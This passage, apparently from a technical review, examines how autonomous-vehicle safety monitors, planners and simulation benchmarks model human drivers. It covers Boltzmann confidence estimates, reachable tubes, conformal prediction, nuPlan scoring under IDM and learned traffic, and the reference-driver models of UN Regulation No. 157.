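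The drone with β = 0.05 came closer to people than the adaptive one, which is odd because a robot with almost no trust in its model should be the most careful. The reason may be that a modelled person with a very low β picks a nearly random direction at every step. Ten one-metre steps in random directions usually end about 3 metres from the start, whereas a real person walking purposefully towards an unknown goal covers 10 metres. Low confidence in this model therefore means predicting aimless wandering, which takes people much less far than the worst case.

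### What "probabilistically safe" is conditional on

The drone's planner rejects a path if the predicted chance of a collision exceeds 1% at any moment. Fisac and colleagues call the resulting plans probabilistically safe and acknowledge that any such guarantee is "tied to the model".

Part of the guarantee is a proven worst-case limit on how far the drone can stray from its planned path, provided that wind and other disturbances stay within known bounds. The part about the person is much weaker. It assumes that people act as the Boltzmann formula describes, with the utilities and goals in the software, that the belief about β is well calibrated, and that the person does not react to the drone. Fisac and colleagues argue that a person who does react will usually try to avoid a collision, but this doesn't always help, as when two people step aside in the same direction.

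Even if all of this holds, the chance of a collision over the whole flight can exceed 1%. The planner uses the highest collision probability at any single moment as its estimate for the entire path, which Fisac and colleagues concede is optimistic. If the chance is 0.9% at each of ten moments, the planner accepts the path, although the total chance could be as high as 9%. They argue that the drone keeps replanning and can change course when the risk rises. That is reasonable for a drone flying at 0.25 m/s but less so for a car on a motorway, which may no longer be able to stop in time.

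### Leaders and followers

A driver at a merge responds to the car alongside. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) includes this response by giving the driver one of two roles. A leader picks a path expecting the other car to adapt, and a follower picks a path in response to what the other car is doing. In both roles, the driver chooses among paths by the Boltzmann formula. The software calculates the reward of each path from the automated car's plan if the driver is a follower, and from the automated car's best response to the driver if the driver is a leader.

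The monitor knows neither the role nor β, so it keeps a joint belief over both, with β restricted to 0.1, 1 and 20. At each step, it does the following:

1. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule from the latest stretch of driving.
2. It averages the predictions over all combinations of role and β, which gives each candidate path for the next two seconds a single probability.
3. It discards every path whose probability is 0.001 or less.
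4. It finds the most extreme acceleration, braking and steering in the remaining paths and takes these as the driver's limits.
5. It looks up the backward reachable tube for those limits in a set computed beforehand.

Within the limits, the monitor still allows for the worst case, in which the modelled driver holds the most dangerous permitted action for the full two seconds. Holding one action avoids the aimless wandering of the drone study.

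If the driver clearly fits one role, many paths fall below the probability threshold and the tube shrinks. If neither role explains the driving, the belief moves towards β = 0.1, where all paths are almost equally probable. No path should then fall below the threshold, so the limits widen and the monitor returns to worst-case protection.

That return depends on which candidate paths the software generates and how many. The limits can't be wider than the most extreme path. With more than 1,000 candidates, an even spread gives each a probability below 0.001, so the rule would discard them all just when the model has failed. Near-duplicate paths can also make the rule discard common behavior. Suppose a model gives yielding a 73% chance and going first 27%, and the software represents each by 500 slightly different paths. The rule keeps the yielding paths, which each have a probability of about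 0.0015, and discards the paths for going first, which each have about 0.0005. The monitor would then no longer guard against the driver going first, despite the 27% chance the model gives it.

### Tests in simulation and on recordings

Tian and colleagues simulated merges into a roundabout and lane changes on a highway, with 20 encounters for each type of driver. One type followed the leader–follower model, another followed it with some noise, and a third held its controls constant, like a distracted driver. The override rate is the share of time the safety controller was in charge.

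| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full tube | Roundabout, adjusted tube | Highway, full tube | Highway, adjusted tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it noisily | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The adjusted tube reduced interventions when the driver model was right and matched the full tube when the model was wrong. With drivers who followed the model, the adjusted tube raised the automated car's reward by 28% at the roundabout and 24% on the highway. There were no collisions with either tube, but that result in 20 encounters is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%.

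Removing either part of the method made it perform worse. When Tian and colleagues left out β, so that the monitor inferred the driver's role but always trusted the model, the automated car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of roundabout encounters. The monitor's override rate was only 11.3, because the tube had shrunk around actions that the driver was not taking. When they kept β but used a model in which drivers ignore the automated car, there were no collisions, but the override rate with a cooperative driver was 24.7, about the same as with the full tube. That model did not account for drivers making room, so the monitor's confidence in it stayed low.

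The 25% figure is good evidence that trusting a driver model unconditionally is dangerous, but weaker evidence that inferring β solves the problem. Tian and colleagues tested only one kind of driver outside the model, and that driver's constant controls are easy to recognise as a poor fit.

In a replay of 200 recorded encounters between pairs of cars, one car in each pair stood in for the automated vehicle. The adjusted tube was significantly smaller than the full one and flagged fewer encounters as unsafe. Real drivers still entered it, and even entered the smallest tube that would have covered what the other driver actually did.

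This shows that the monitor would raise fewer false alarms in normal traffic, but not that it prevents crashes, because recorded drivers can't react to an intervention. Tian and colleagues argue that the monitor still protects because the adjusted tube was larger, on average, than the smallest adequate one. But the tube could still have been too small at some moments, and those are the dangerous ones. They also fitted the driver's reward weights to recordings from the same dataset, so the model may fit drivers elsewhere less well.

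### A change of mind that β barely registers

β measures how surprising an action is, so it responds strongly to strange behaviour and weakly to behaviour that is merely less common. The three-action example, in which yielding is worth 1.0, going first 0.8 and hesitating 0, shows how large the difference is. Suppose a monitor starts with a belief of 0.05 in β = 1 and 0.95 in β = 5, and then sees one action.

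| Observed action | Probability if β = 1 | Probability if β = 5 | New belief in β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Go first | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Hesitate | 0.17 | 0.005 | 0.64 |

One hesitation raises the belief in β = 1 from 0.05 to 0.05 × 0.168 / (0.05 × 0.168 + 0.95 × 0.0049), or 0.64, which is enough for the monitor to treat the driver model as unreliable. One move towards going first raises it only to 0.07, although that move is more urgent for a car that predicted the driver would yield.

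The predictions hardly change either. Before the driver acts, the monitor assigns a probability of 27.3% to going first. After the driver goes, it assigns 27.5% to the same action at the next moment. It would take nine such moves in a row, or 1.8 seconds at five observations per second, to raise the probability of β = 1 above one half. Even then, the monitor would assign a higher probability to yielding, because yielding is the best action under every positive β.

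A monitor that discards only very improbable actions would still guard against a manoeuvre with a 27% chance. The danger is greater when the second manoeuvre is slightly less attractive. At β = 20, the highest value in Tian and colleagues' study, an action worth 0.35 less than the best one has a probability below 0.001, so a monitor that assumed β = 20 would ignore it. With three actions, assigning just 1% probability to β = 0.1 is enough to keep the monitor from ignoring it.

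Inferring roles largely solves the problem. For example, followers might value yielding at 1 and leaders might value going first at 1, with everything else worth 0 and the two roles equally likely at the start. After one move towards going first, the monitor assigns a 98% probability to the driver being a leader and a 96% probability to the same action next. If the driver instead yields once and then goes, the probability of β = 1 rises to 49%, because neither role explains both moves. A monitor without roles gives β = 1 a probability of only 4% after the same two moves.

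Roles help only if the modeller has included the right ones. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to a robot arm that learns what people want. They note that the method can fail when a person cares about something missing from the robot's model but the model still explains their behaviour fairly well. The robot then mistakes the misspecification for slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as models become more flexible. They see no remedy except much more input from the person, and a merge lasting a few seconds provides little.

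Other planners infer the driver's intention without measuring overall confidence in the driver model. *RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia et al., 2024) keeps a Bayesian belief over a list of intentions, such as keeping speed, slowing down and changing lanes. The automated car's plan starts with a short segment that keeps the risk acceptable under all of them, then branches into a separate continuation for each. This handles several possible intentions well, but the car must identify the right one by the time the plan branches, or it may follow the wrong branch and crash. The beliefs also add up to one even when none of the listed intentions fits, so the car can still be confident in one of them after the driver does something very odd.

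### How late is too late

A monitor can lower its confidence in the driver model only after the driver has done something unexpected, and by then the car may be too close to stop. Nakamura and Bansal (2022) studied two such cases in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*. Their monitor uses a forward reachable tube, which contains every position the other car could reach in the next three seconds. Computing a new tube whenever confidence changes is normally too slow, so they trained a neural network beforehand on a family of tubes. Checking for a collision then took about 4 milliseconds.

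The predictions come from Trajectron++, a neural network that gives an average and a spread for each of the other driver's controls. Nakamura and Bansal divide the variance by β, a confidence value between 0.03 and 1. At the lowest confidence, 0.03, the spread is almost six times as wide as the original.

In the first case, a car stopped in the rightmost lane begins a U-turn while the automated car approaches at 21 m/s. In the second, a driver runs a stop sign. The network had predicted that this car would stay still because the cars around it did.

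| Case | Distance from the stop line at detection, with confidence estimate | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 52.5 m | 10.5 m |
| Stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.8 m |

In both cases, the automated car stopped in time with the confidence estimate and crashed without it. At full braking of 10 m/s², a car travelling at 21 m/s needs 22 metres to stop, so this left a margin of 1.2 to 1.5 seconds. The recordings contain one observation every half second, so two or three additional ambiguous observations would have used up that margin.

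Nakamura and Bansal started with equal belief in high and low confidence, a much higher prior on low confidence than the 0.05 in the three-action example. The prior matters a great deal when there is little time. In that example, one hesitation raises the belief in β = 1 to 0.97 from a prior of 0.5, but only to 0.03 from a prior of 0.001. A high prior on low confidence makes the car start each encounter cautiously, including the great majority in which nothing unusual happens.

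Nakamura and Bansal's monitor guards against a central range of each control that contains only 7.5% of the predicted probability. At the lowest confidence, the wider range covers actions to which the original prediction gave a total probability of about 41%. A narrow range of controls can still produce a large tube, because the modelled driver may hold an extreme value for three seconds. They chose the 7.5% threshold to give tubes of realistic size. It isn't a safety level, and nobody could turn it into a claim about crash rates.

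The lowest β was also tuned by hand until the car behaved safely in these two cases without being overly cautious. The results therefore show that a confidence estimate can give an earlier warning, but they don't show that settings chosen in advance would work in another unusual encounter.

### Guarantees that lapse when the driver changes

Recent methods rely less on driver models, and their guarantees depend on other assumptions. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes software that starts with a set of accelerations a driver is likely to use and enlarges the set whenever the driver uses one outside it. The automated car always keeps a backup plan that avoids every position the driver could reach with accelerations from the current set.

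Yang and colleagues prove that the car remains safe and always has a valid plan as long as no enlargement occurs. In normal driving, the theorem requires the time between enlargements to exceed the planning horizon. A driver who has never braked harder than 2 m/s² triggers an enlargement by suddenly braking at 7 m/s², so the proof doesn't cover the manoeuvre that matters most. The car may still avoid a crash, since the software reacts at the next step.

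Yang and colleagues point out that a developer can close this gap by including worst-case accelerations in the set from the start. But the set only grows, so the backup plan would then have to be as cautious with every driver as a worst-case monitor is.

### Conformal prediction

Many newer methods use conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a margin for future ones without assuming a particular distribution. Suppose a developer has recorded 99 prediction errors, and the 95th smallest is 1.8 metres. The next error will then be at most 1.8 metres with probability at least 95%. This works for any predictor, including a badly misspecified driver model, which gets a wider margin.

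The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new case could equally well have appeared anywhere among the old ones. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that the guarantee is also marginal, so it holds on average over all cases. For example, if one merge in ten is contested, a margin that works in 99% of easy merges and 59% of contested ones works in 95% of merges overall.

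Merging also makes the first requirement harder to meet. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) explains that a robot's new plan changes how people move, which breaks a guarantee calibrated on their earlier movements. The paper's method simulates people's reactions to each plan and recalculates the margin. The calibration data then come from simulated people, so the guarantee again depends on a model of human behaviour.

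Another approach adjusts the margin as errors occur. *CoCoNav* (2026), a method for robots in crowds, uses feedback to widen or narrow the margin and, under stated conditions, limits the long-run share of misses. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) describes such online guarantees as asymptotic and independent of the particular input. A long-run miss rate of 5% allows 50 misses in 1,000 predictions, and all 50 could be consecutive. At five predictions per second, that run of misses would last 10 seconds, longer than most merges.

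### Certifying the monitor and its inference together

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, applies conformal prediction to a whole monitor, a belief-space safety filter, instead of a margin. The filter includes the car's beliefs about the other person in the max-min game, so it can account for what the car will learn during the encounter. The *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) reports that such filters were less conservative in driving scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

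In Hu's simulation, a car meets someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider and may be heading for any of nine points. Once the estimated probability of one of these possibilities falls below a threshold, the filter stops guarding against the actions that only that possibility would allow. In theory, the car is safe as long as the person's actual movements are always among those the filter still guards against. Hu calls this condition the Inference Hypothesis and considers it too strong to assume in practice, partly because the inference may lag behind the person's behaviour.

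The simulated person was a program trained to cause failures, and it learned to move so ambiguously that the car's belief stayed close to evenly split. In 1,000 trials, the belief-space filter kept the car safe 94.3% of the time and let it finish 99.8% of its trips. A filter that ignored beliefs kept the car safe 77.7% of the time and let it finish 37.6% of its trips. This second filter guards against the worst case and should in principle be safer, so errors in the neural networks that approximate these filters probably explain part of the gap.

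For the certificate, Hu ran 20,000 simulations, of which 438 ended unsafely. A statistical bound then gives a safety level of at least 97.34%, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that the bound is wrong. The car's inference failed in 475 runs (2.4%), and 338 of those (71%) ended unsafely, compared with about 0.5% of the runs in which the inference was right. The runs with failed inference accounted for 77% of all unsafe runs.

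Hu therefore trained a classifier to recognise starting situations where the inference was likely to fail, and certified the filter only for the rest. A new set of 20,000 runs produced 107 failures, and the certified level rose to 99.21%. The inference was wrong in 101 of those failures.

The certificate applies to this opponent and to encounters drawn from the same distribution as the simulations. It also assumes that the filter's interventions don't change that distribution. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than the trained opponent. This is plausible, but it is an observation from experiments, not part of the proof. A pedestrian looking at a phone isn't trying to cause a crash but might still move in ways the opponent never did.

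The classifier rejected 4.67% of starting situations, and the certificate does not cover them. For these situations, Hu suggests switching to a more conservative filter or, in assisted driving, handing control back to the human driver. A car without a driver has only the first option, and it needs a conservative filter certified for those situations.

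## Simulated traffic and the scores of automated vehicles

Hu's certificate covers encounters with a single simulated person. Developers who want to compare whole planners need thousands of traffic scenes, which they usually take from recordings. They then have to decide what the other road users should do once the automated car leaves the recorded driver's path.

### How nuPlan scores a planner

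nuPlan, a public benchmark for planners, draws on 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In an open-loop test, the simulator plays back a recording and compares the planner's intended path with the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the planner's decisions move the car, so a late decision to brake leaves it closer to the car in front, and the planner has to deal with that.

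Closed-loop testing gives better evidence, but the simulator has to control the other road users. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) describes two ways of doing this in nuPlan. In non-reactive traffic, the other road users repeat their recorded movements, so if the automated car drives more slowly than the human did, the car behind may run into it. In reactive traffic, each car starts from its recorded position and speed, then follows the centre line of its lane while the IDM sets its acceleration. This prevents many of the false collisions, but an IDM car still does not respond to a car alongside it at a merge.

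The score for a scene starts with a weighted average of four measures: keeping a sufficient time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), obeying the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). The simulator then multiplies the result by zero if the car left the drivable area or made too little progress, and by zero or one half if it caused a collision or drove into oncoming lanes. A planner's final score is its average over all scenes, out of 100. The score alone can't support a claim about crash rates, because a planner with 90 points may have failed completely in one scene out of ten, or it may have lost a few points for comfort and progress in every scene and never crashed.

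The planner PDM-Closed generates several candidate paths with different speeds and offsets from the lane centre, simulates them, and picks the best. Its nuPlan scores are high partly because it picks paths by a measure close to nuPlan's own score.

### Pedestrians on replay

In nuPlan, only vehicles react to the planner being tested. Karnchanachari and colleagues replay pedestrians and cyclists from the recording because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". The choice is understandable, but it means the test omits the reactions that a planner is most likely to get wrong.

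Suppose the recorded driver stopped at a zebra crossing and a pedestrian walked across. If the planner doesn't stop, the replayed pedestrian still steps in front of the car, although a real one might have waited, so the planner may look more dangerous than it is. Now suppose the recorded driver went first and the pedestrian crossed afterwards. If the planner stops to let the pedestrian go, the pedestrian still waits until the recorded moment, so the planner loses points for progress and looks needlessly slow.

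The nuPlan score can't show whether the way a car approaches a crossing makes people hesitate, turn back or step out. A good score is therefore very weak evidence about traffic that mixes cars with pedestrians and cyclists. The recordings also exclude night driving and heavy rain.

### Replacing the IDM cars

Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, kept nuPlan's scenes and scoring but replaced the IDM cars with SMART, a neural network trained on nuPlan's recordings. SMART predicts each car's next movement much as a language model predicts the next word, choosing from 1,024 short movements every half second. They tested 13 planners and a replay of the human driver. These are some of the scores on Val14, a standard set from which they used 1,090 scenes:

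| Planner | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 80 | 76 |
| CaRL | 93 | 90 |
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 89 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83 | 78 |
| PlanTF | 77 | 72 |
| IDM used as a planner | 77 | 77 |
| Urban Driver | 51 | 43 |

No planner scored higher overall in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic, and Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are. IDM cars leave large gaps and yield early. With SMART, the learned planners' scores fell most for time to collision, progress, comfort and at-fault collisions, and barely changed for staying on the road and within the speed limit.

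IDM cars also make some manoeuvres harder than they should be. In lane changes and several kinds of turn, scores fell less with SMART traffic, or rose, because SMART cars respond to vehicles in neighbouring lanes. When the IDM is also the planner, neither the planner nor the traffic responds to the other until they share a lane. Replacing the traffic with SMART raised this planner's score by up to 12% in some types of scene. Its average stayed at 77 because IDM traffic had made some scenes too hard and others too easy, and the two errors offset each other.

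A shift of 3 to 5 points is large for this field. Changing the simulated traffic moved Diffusion Planner's score by 5 points, about as much as the 4.73-point gain over Diffusion Planner that *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports on Val14 in reactive simulation. *ExecDiffuser* still uses nuPlan's original traffic and presents its gain as particularly relevant to interaction.

The evidence that IDM traffic distorts rankings is weaker. Apart from ties, only one pair of planners swapped ranks on Val14. Hagedorn and colleagues also report that planners trained to imitate people lost more points than rule-based ones on Val14 (5.2 against 2.0) but fewer on a harder set (2.8 against 4.5). The rule-based figures come from only two planners, which lost 7 and 2 points on the harder set.

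They also ran a stress test with ten lane changes at each of three traffic densities. In dense traffic, replacing IDM cars with SMART cars lowered the scores of PDM-Closed from 62 to 46, CaRL from 66 to 29 and PlanCNN from 61 to zero, while Diffusion Planner rose from 16 to 27. One scene can move these averages by up to ten points, and the lane change was often impossible. *CaRL* (2025) presents its planner as the first purely learned one to beat PDM-Closed in both of nuPlan's original kinds of traffic, but that planner was trained among IDM cars. Its fall in the stress test is still a useful warning that a planner trained this way can learn to depend on drivers who always leave room.

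### Opposite results on the same scenes

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also replaces the IDM cars with learned ones. Its model is a diffusion network, which refines random noise step by step into plausible paths. The model controls only the cars that interact most with the automated car, judged by distance, relative speed and heading. The other cars follow their recorded paths.

On randomly chosen scenes, this change raised the human recording from 75.86 to 94.25 and Diffusion Planner from 83.21 to 88.46. PDM-Closed slipped from 91.64 to 90.62. Both studies also used the same set of 280 hard scenes, where their results can be compared directly:

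| Planner | Hagedorn: IDM | Hagedorn: SMART | Peng: IDM | Peng: diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 69 | 64 | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 | 72 | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| PlanTF | 59 | 58 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 63 | 68.83 | 75.70 |

PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points when SMART controls the other cars, but loses to it by 8 in nuPlan-R. The two IDM columns agree to within 1.5 points, so differences in the planners or the scoring can't explain much of this disagreement, and it must come from the learned traffic. Both papers describe their learned traffic as more realistic than the IDM.

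A replayed human driver can't respond to anything, so its score tends to fall when the cars around it stop doing what they did in the recording, however realistic their new behaviour is. But the human scores in nuPlan-R are close to those in fully replayed traffic. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) reports 94.03 on random scenes and 85.96 on hard ones when everyone repeats the recording, and the nuPlan-R scores are 94.25 and 85.85. The planners' scores are also similar. In fully replayed traffic, *ExecDiffuser* lists PDM-Closed at 90.05 and 65.08 and Diffusion Planner at 89.19 and 75.99, all within 2.3 points of their nuPlan-R scores.

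nuPlan-R's traffic therefore produces almost the same scores as traffic that doesn't react at all. The likeliest reason is that its cars stay close to the recording, since most of them replay it and the network has learned to imitate the rest. SMART moves all the simulated cars, so its scenes can drift further. Staying close to the recording would also favour planners trained on recordings, such as PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. Neither study tested this explanation. It is also possible that real drivers would adapt very little in 15 seconds, in which case nuPlan-R is right to keep the reactions small. Peng and colleagues do show examples of their cars yielding and steering around the automated car.

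The set's designers chose the hard scenes by running PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each type and keeping the 20 where it scored lowest. This puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage against planners that fail in other scenes. Diffusion Planner's higher score in nuPlan-R is therefore poor evidence that learned planners handle difficult interactions better in general.

### Rules that reward resemblance

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) at Torc Robotics, which develops automated trucks, argue in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* that these shifts come partly from how scores are built. They ran their own planner among IDM cars in 150 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and used a 25-rule score to compare it with a replay of the human driver.

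Two of the rules measure how far the car strays from the human's recorded path, so a replay of the human's drive automatically gets full marks on them. The planner averaged 10.1 points less than the human on those two rules, but only 0.04 points less on sixteen rules about safety and traffic law. A car thus loses points for taking a different but equally lawful path. If more reactive traffic pushes a planner off the recorded path, rules of this kind will lower its score even when it drives well.

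This criticism of such rules is sound, but applying it to nuPlan is still conjecture. Hajieghrary and colleagues used another simulator and another score, and nuPlan's closed-loop score has no rule about distance from the recorded path, except possibly in its progress measure. Their average also hides differences that would matter to a safety assessor. The planner was 2.9 points worse than the human at staying on drivable surfaces and 2.3 points worse on speed limits, and it partly offset this by keeping better following distances.

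### Rare events and a small error in β

To estimate how often an automated car will crash, a developer needs to know the frequency of events that rarely appear in recordings. Sarkar and Czarnecki used bounded rationality for this purpose in their 2019 paper on sampling rare events. The approach is useful because a Boltzmann model assigns a probability even to an error that nobody has recorded.

The probability of a dangerous error is extremely sensitive to β. Suppose that pulling out in front of an approaching car has a utility 10 below that of the best action. Its odds relative to the best action are exp(−10β), which is about 1 in 22,000 at β = 1.0 and 1 in 3,000 at β = 0.8. Lowering β by 0.2 therefore multiplies the odds by exp(2), or about 7.4. If a crash requires two drivers to make such an error independently, the factor is 7.4 squared, or about 55.

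The difference between β = 1.0 and β = 0.8 barely shows in ordinary driving. When two acceptable actions differ in utility by 1, the modelled driver picks the worse one 27% of the time at β = 1.0 and 31% at β = 0.8. With 1,000 observed choices of this kind and a true β of 1.0, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.86 to 1.14. Even if the model is exactly right, the odds of the dangerous action differ by a factor of 16 between the two ends of that interval.

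Running more simulations doesn't remove this uncertainty. Engineers often simulate drivers who err more than real ones, then correct for it by giving each error less weight. At β = 0.3, the modelled driver in this example pulls out in about 5% of decisions, so the simulation produces many errors. To estimate the real frequency, the engineer counts each error as 0.001 of an event if the true β is 1.0, or as 0.007 if it is 0.8. The simulation can't determine the true β, so a very precise crash rate may still be wrong by a factor of seven.

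The utility assigned to a crash matters just as much. At β = 1, the odds that a simulated driver takes a dangerous action over the best one are 7.4 times as high if its utility is set 8 below the best action's rather than 10 below. Recorded traffic contains too few crashes to show which value is right, and some modellers, such as Huang and colleagues, set the collision weight by hand.

No value of β can account for drivers who aren't looking, either. Suppose one driver in 1,000 isn't looking and has a 5% chance of pulling out. These drivers add 1 error per 20,000 decisions, more than all the attentive drivers contribute at β = 1.0. A modeller could fit the ordinary choices of the other 999 drivers perfectly and still report less than half the true error rate.

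### A current defence of bounded rationality

In *EvoQRE*, Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026) argue that bounded rationality makes simulated traffic more realistic. Their simulated drivers play a quantal response equilibrium, as in the model fitted to left turns, but over many successive moves. Each driver learns by trial and error to maximise its reward plus a bonus, weighted by 1/β, for keeping its choices varied. The drivers train inside a neural network that predicts how traffic scenes develop.

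Pham and colleagues report these results for eight-second simulations based on Waymo recordings:

| Model | Surprise at human actions (bits) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| EvoQRE | 2.83 | 1.2% |
| VBD, a diffusion network | 2.87 | 1.9% |
| Perfectly rational drivers | 3.44 | 1.1% |
| SMART | 3.21 | 2.8% |

The first column measures how improbable people's actions are under each model, so lower is better. EvoQRE scores 0.61 bits lower than the model with perfectly rational drivers, which means it typically gives a human action about one and a half times the probability. This supports noisy rationality over perfect rationality. It doesn't show that drivers are noisily rational, because VBD assumes nothing about rationality and does about equally well, given the reported variation of 0.04 to 0.05 bits between training runs.

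Pham and colleagues reported all these figures themselves, in a preprint that misattributes SMART and another well-known model. They also placed PDM-Closed among their simulated drivers and took its high nuPlan score, 0.847 on a scale from 0 to 1, as evidence that the drivers were realistic. This evidence is hard to accept, because drivers that accommodate PDM-Closed would also raise its score, and its score fell when Hagedorn and colleagues made the traffic more realistic.

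If the 1.2% collision rate is the share of eight-second runs with a collision, these drivers crash about once every 11 minutes. That may be tolerable for comparing models, but nobody could use such traffic to estimate a real crash rate.

The most useful results for safety claims come from varying β, which Pham and colleagues call λ:

| β | Runs with a TTC below 3 s | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
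| 2 | 34.2% | 2.96 |
| 5 | 21.6% | 2.85 |
| 10 | 14.7% | 2.81 |
| 15 | 8.1% | 2.88 |

They present this as a way to generate more or fewer dangerous situations on demand, which helps find a planner's weaknesses. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to know how common those situations are. Between β = 5 and β = 15, the fit to human behaviour changes by only 0.03 bits, less than the variation between training runs, while the share of runs with a low time to collision falls from 21.6% to 8.1%. Two simulations can therefore look equally realistic by this measure even though their rates of close encounters differ almost threefold. Actual crashes are rarer still, so their rates could differ by more.

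Pham and colleagues fitted β to human drivers and got an average of 7.2, with about 9.1 for motorway merges and 5.4 for left turns across traffic. Using a separate value for each scenario improved the fit by 6% over a fixed β of 10. This is evidence against using one constant for all driving, although the utilities, rather than β, may differ between scenarios.

They also propose representing distracted drivers by a low β, which again replaces one lasting error with many separate ones. The simulated driver will look erratic and give other road users plenty of warning, whereas a real distracted driver may hold a steady course until the collision.

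### What learned traffic leaves out

A network trained on recordings can learn only from what they contain. At an average of 30 km/h, nuPlan's 1,282 hours of driving cover about 38,000 kilometres. The German calculation about fatal accidents required 6.62 billion kilometres, about 170,000 times as many. Counting every other car in view would narrow the gap but not close it. nuPlan's own drivers also had instructions to drive safely.

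A simulator can remove even the variety that the data contain, depending on how it uses the network. Hagedorn and colleagues made SMART pick the most probable movement each time so that every test would be repeatable. A driver who would yield 73% of the time then always yields, so the test never exposes a planner that relies on the driver yielding. An error that one driver in a thousand makes will almost never be the most probable movement, so this traffic is unlikely to contain it. Their software also allows random choices, and they suggest testing planners that way in future.

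Realism scores don't show these gaps. On the scale used in a Waymo competition, SMART scores 0.76 and the IDM 0.62, but SMART's advantage comes mostly from keeping to the map (0.86 against 0.56) and less from interaction (0.80 against 0.72). No one has shown what score would be high enough for a safety claim.

Peng and colleagues compared time-to-collision values in simulated and recorded traffic and found a divergence of 0.0615 for the IDM and 0.0149 for their own model, where zero means identical distributions. This is a clear improvement for ordinary traffic. But if real drivers spent one moment in 10,000 within a second of a collision and the simulated drivers never did, this omission would add only about 0.00005 bits to the divergence.

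Their checks for implausible behaviour have a similar limit, because the recording itself fails them:

| Traffic | Cars off the road | Collisions between other cars | Collisions with the automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 4.36% | 0.40% | 1.53% |
| IDM | 0% | 0.17% | 2.33% |
| nuPlan-R | 4.79% | 0.44% | 1.45% |

Peng and colleagues treat lower figures as better, which would make the IDM more plausible than real traffic in the first two columns. The 0.40% collision rate for the recorded cars is almost certainly too high. nuPlan's software labels each car's position and size automatically, and small errors can make the boxes around two cars overlap. With false collisions this common in the reference data, the measure can't show whether simulated drivers crash as often as real ones, ten times as often or never.

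## Reference drivers in vehicle regulation

A regulator can judge an automated car in one dangerous situation at a time instead of estimating its crash rate. If another car swerves in front of the automated one and they collide, the regulator only has to decide whether a good human driver would have avoided the crash. This requires a model of one driver over a few seconds, but not an estimate of how often the situation occurs.

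UN Regulation No. 157, the first international regulation for approving automated driving systems, uses reference drivers. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself while a driver stays available to take over. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023) allows up to 130 km/h. The system may operate only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with oncoming traffic physically separated, so the reference drivers mainly have to deal with other motor vehicles.

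An active system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". This phrase is vague, and de Gelder and Op den Camp warned in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2022) that manufacturers and approval authorities might disagree about its meaning. An annex to the regulation therefore offers modelled drivers as guidance for three situations: another car cuts in, the car in front brakes, or the car in front changes lane and reveals a slower one.

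A crash that the modelled driver avoids in simulation counts as preventable. If the modelled driver also crashes, the automated system only has to make the crash less severe. The models define only part of the system's duty, because Regulation No. 157 also requires it to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. That requirement doesn't mention a human driver.

### A driver with fixed thresholds

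The regulation's first model is the "competent and careful" driver model, which the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association also describes in its own safety framework. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, set out how it responds to a cut-in:

1. The driver ignores the other car while it stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane. This is the "wandering zone", which allows for ordinary imprecise steering.
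2. Once the other car leaves the zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the driver can brake.
4. The driver then brakes only if the time to collision (TTC) is below 2 seconds.
5. The braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds and stays there.

This driver has no utilities and no β, is never distracted, and always does the same thing in the same situation. The model still has a few parameters, which in effect define a competent driver as one who needs 1.15 seconds to react, brakes at 7.6 m/s², and never steers around anything. Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation gives neither sources nor reasons for these values, although the manufacturers' association provides some background.

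Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres wide is about to cut in from the middle of its lane. Its side starts 0.85 metres from the line and is still 0.475 metres from it when the car leaves the wandering zone.

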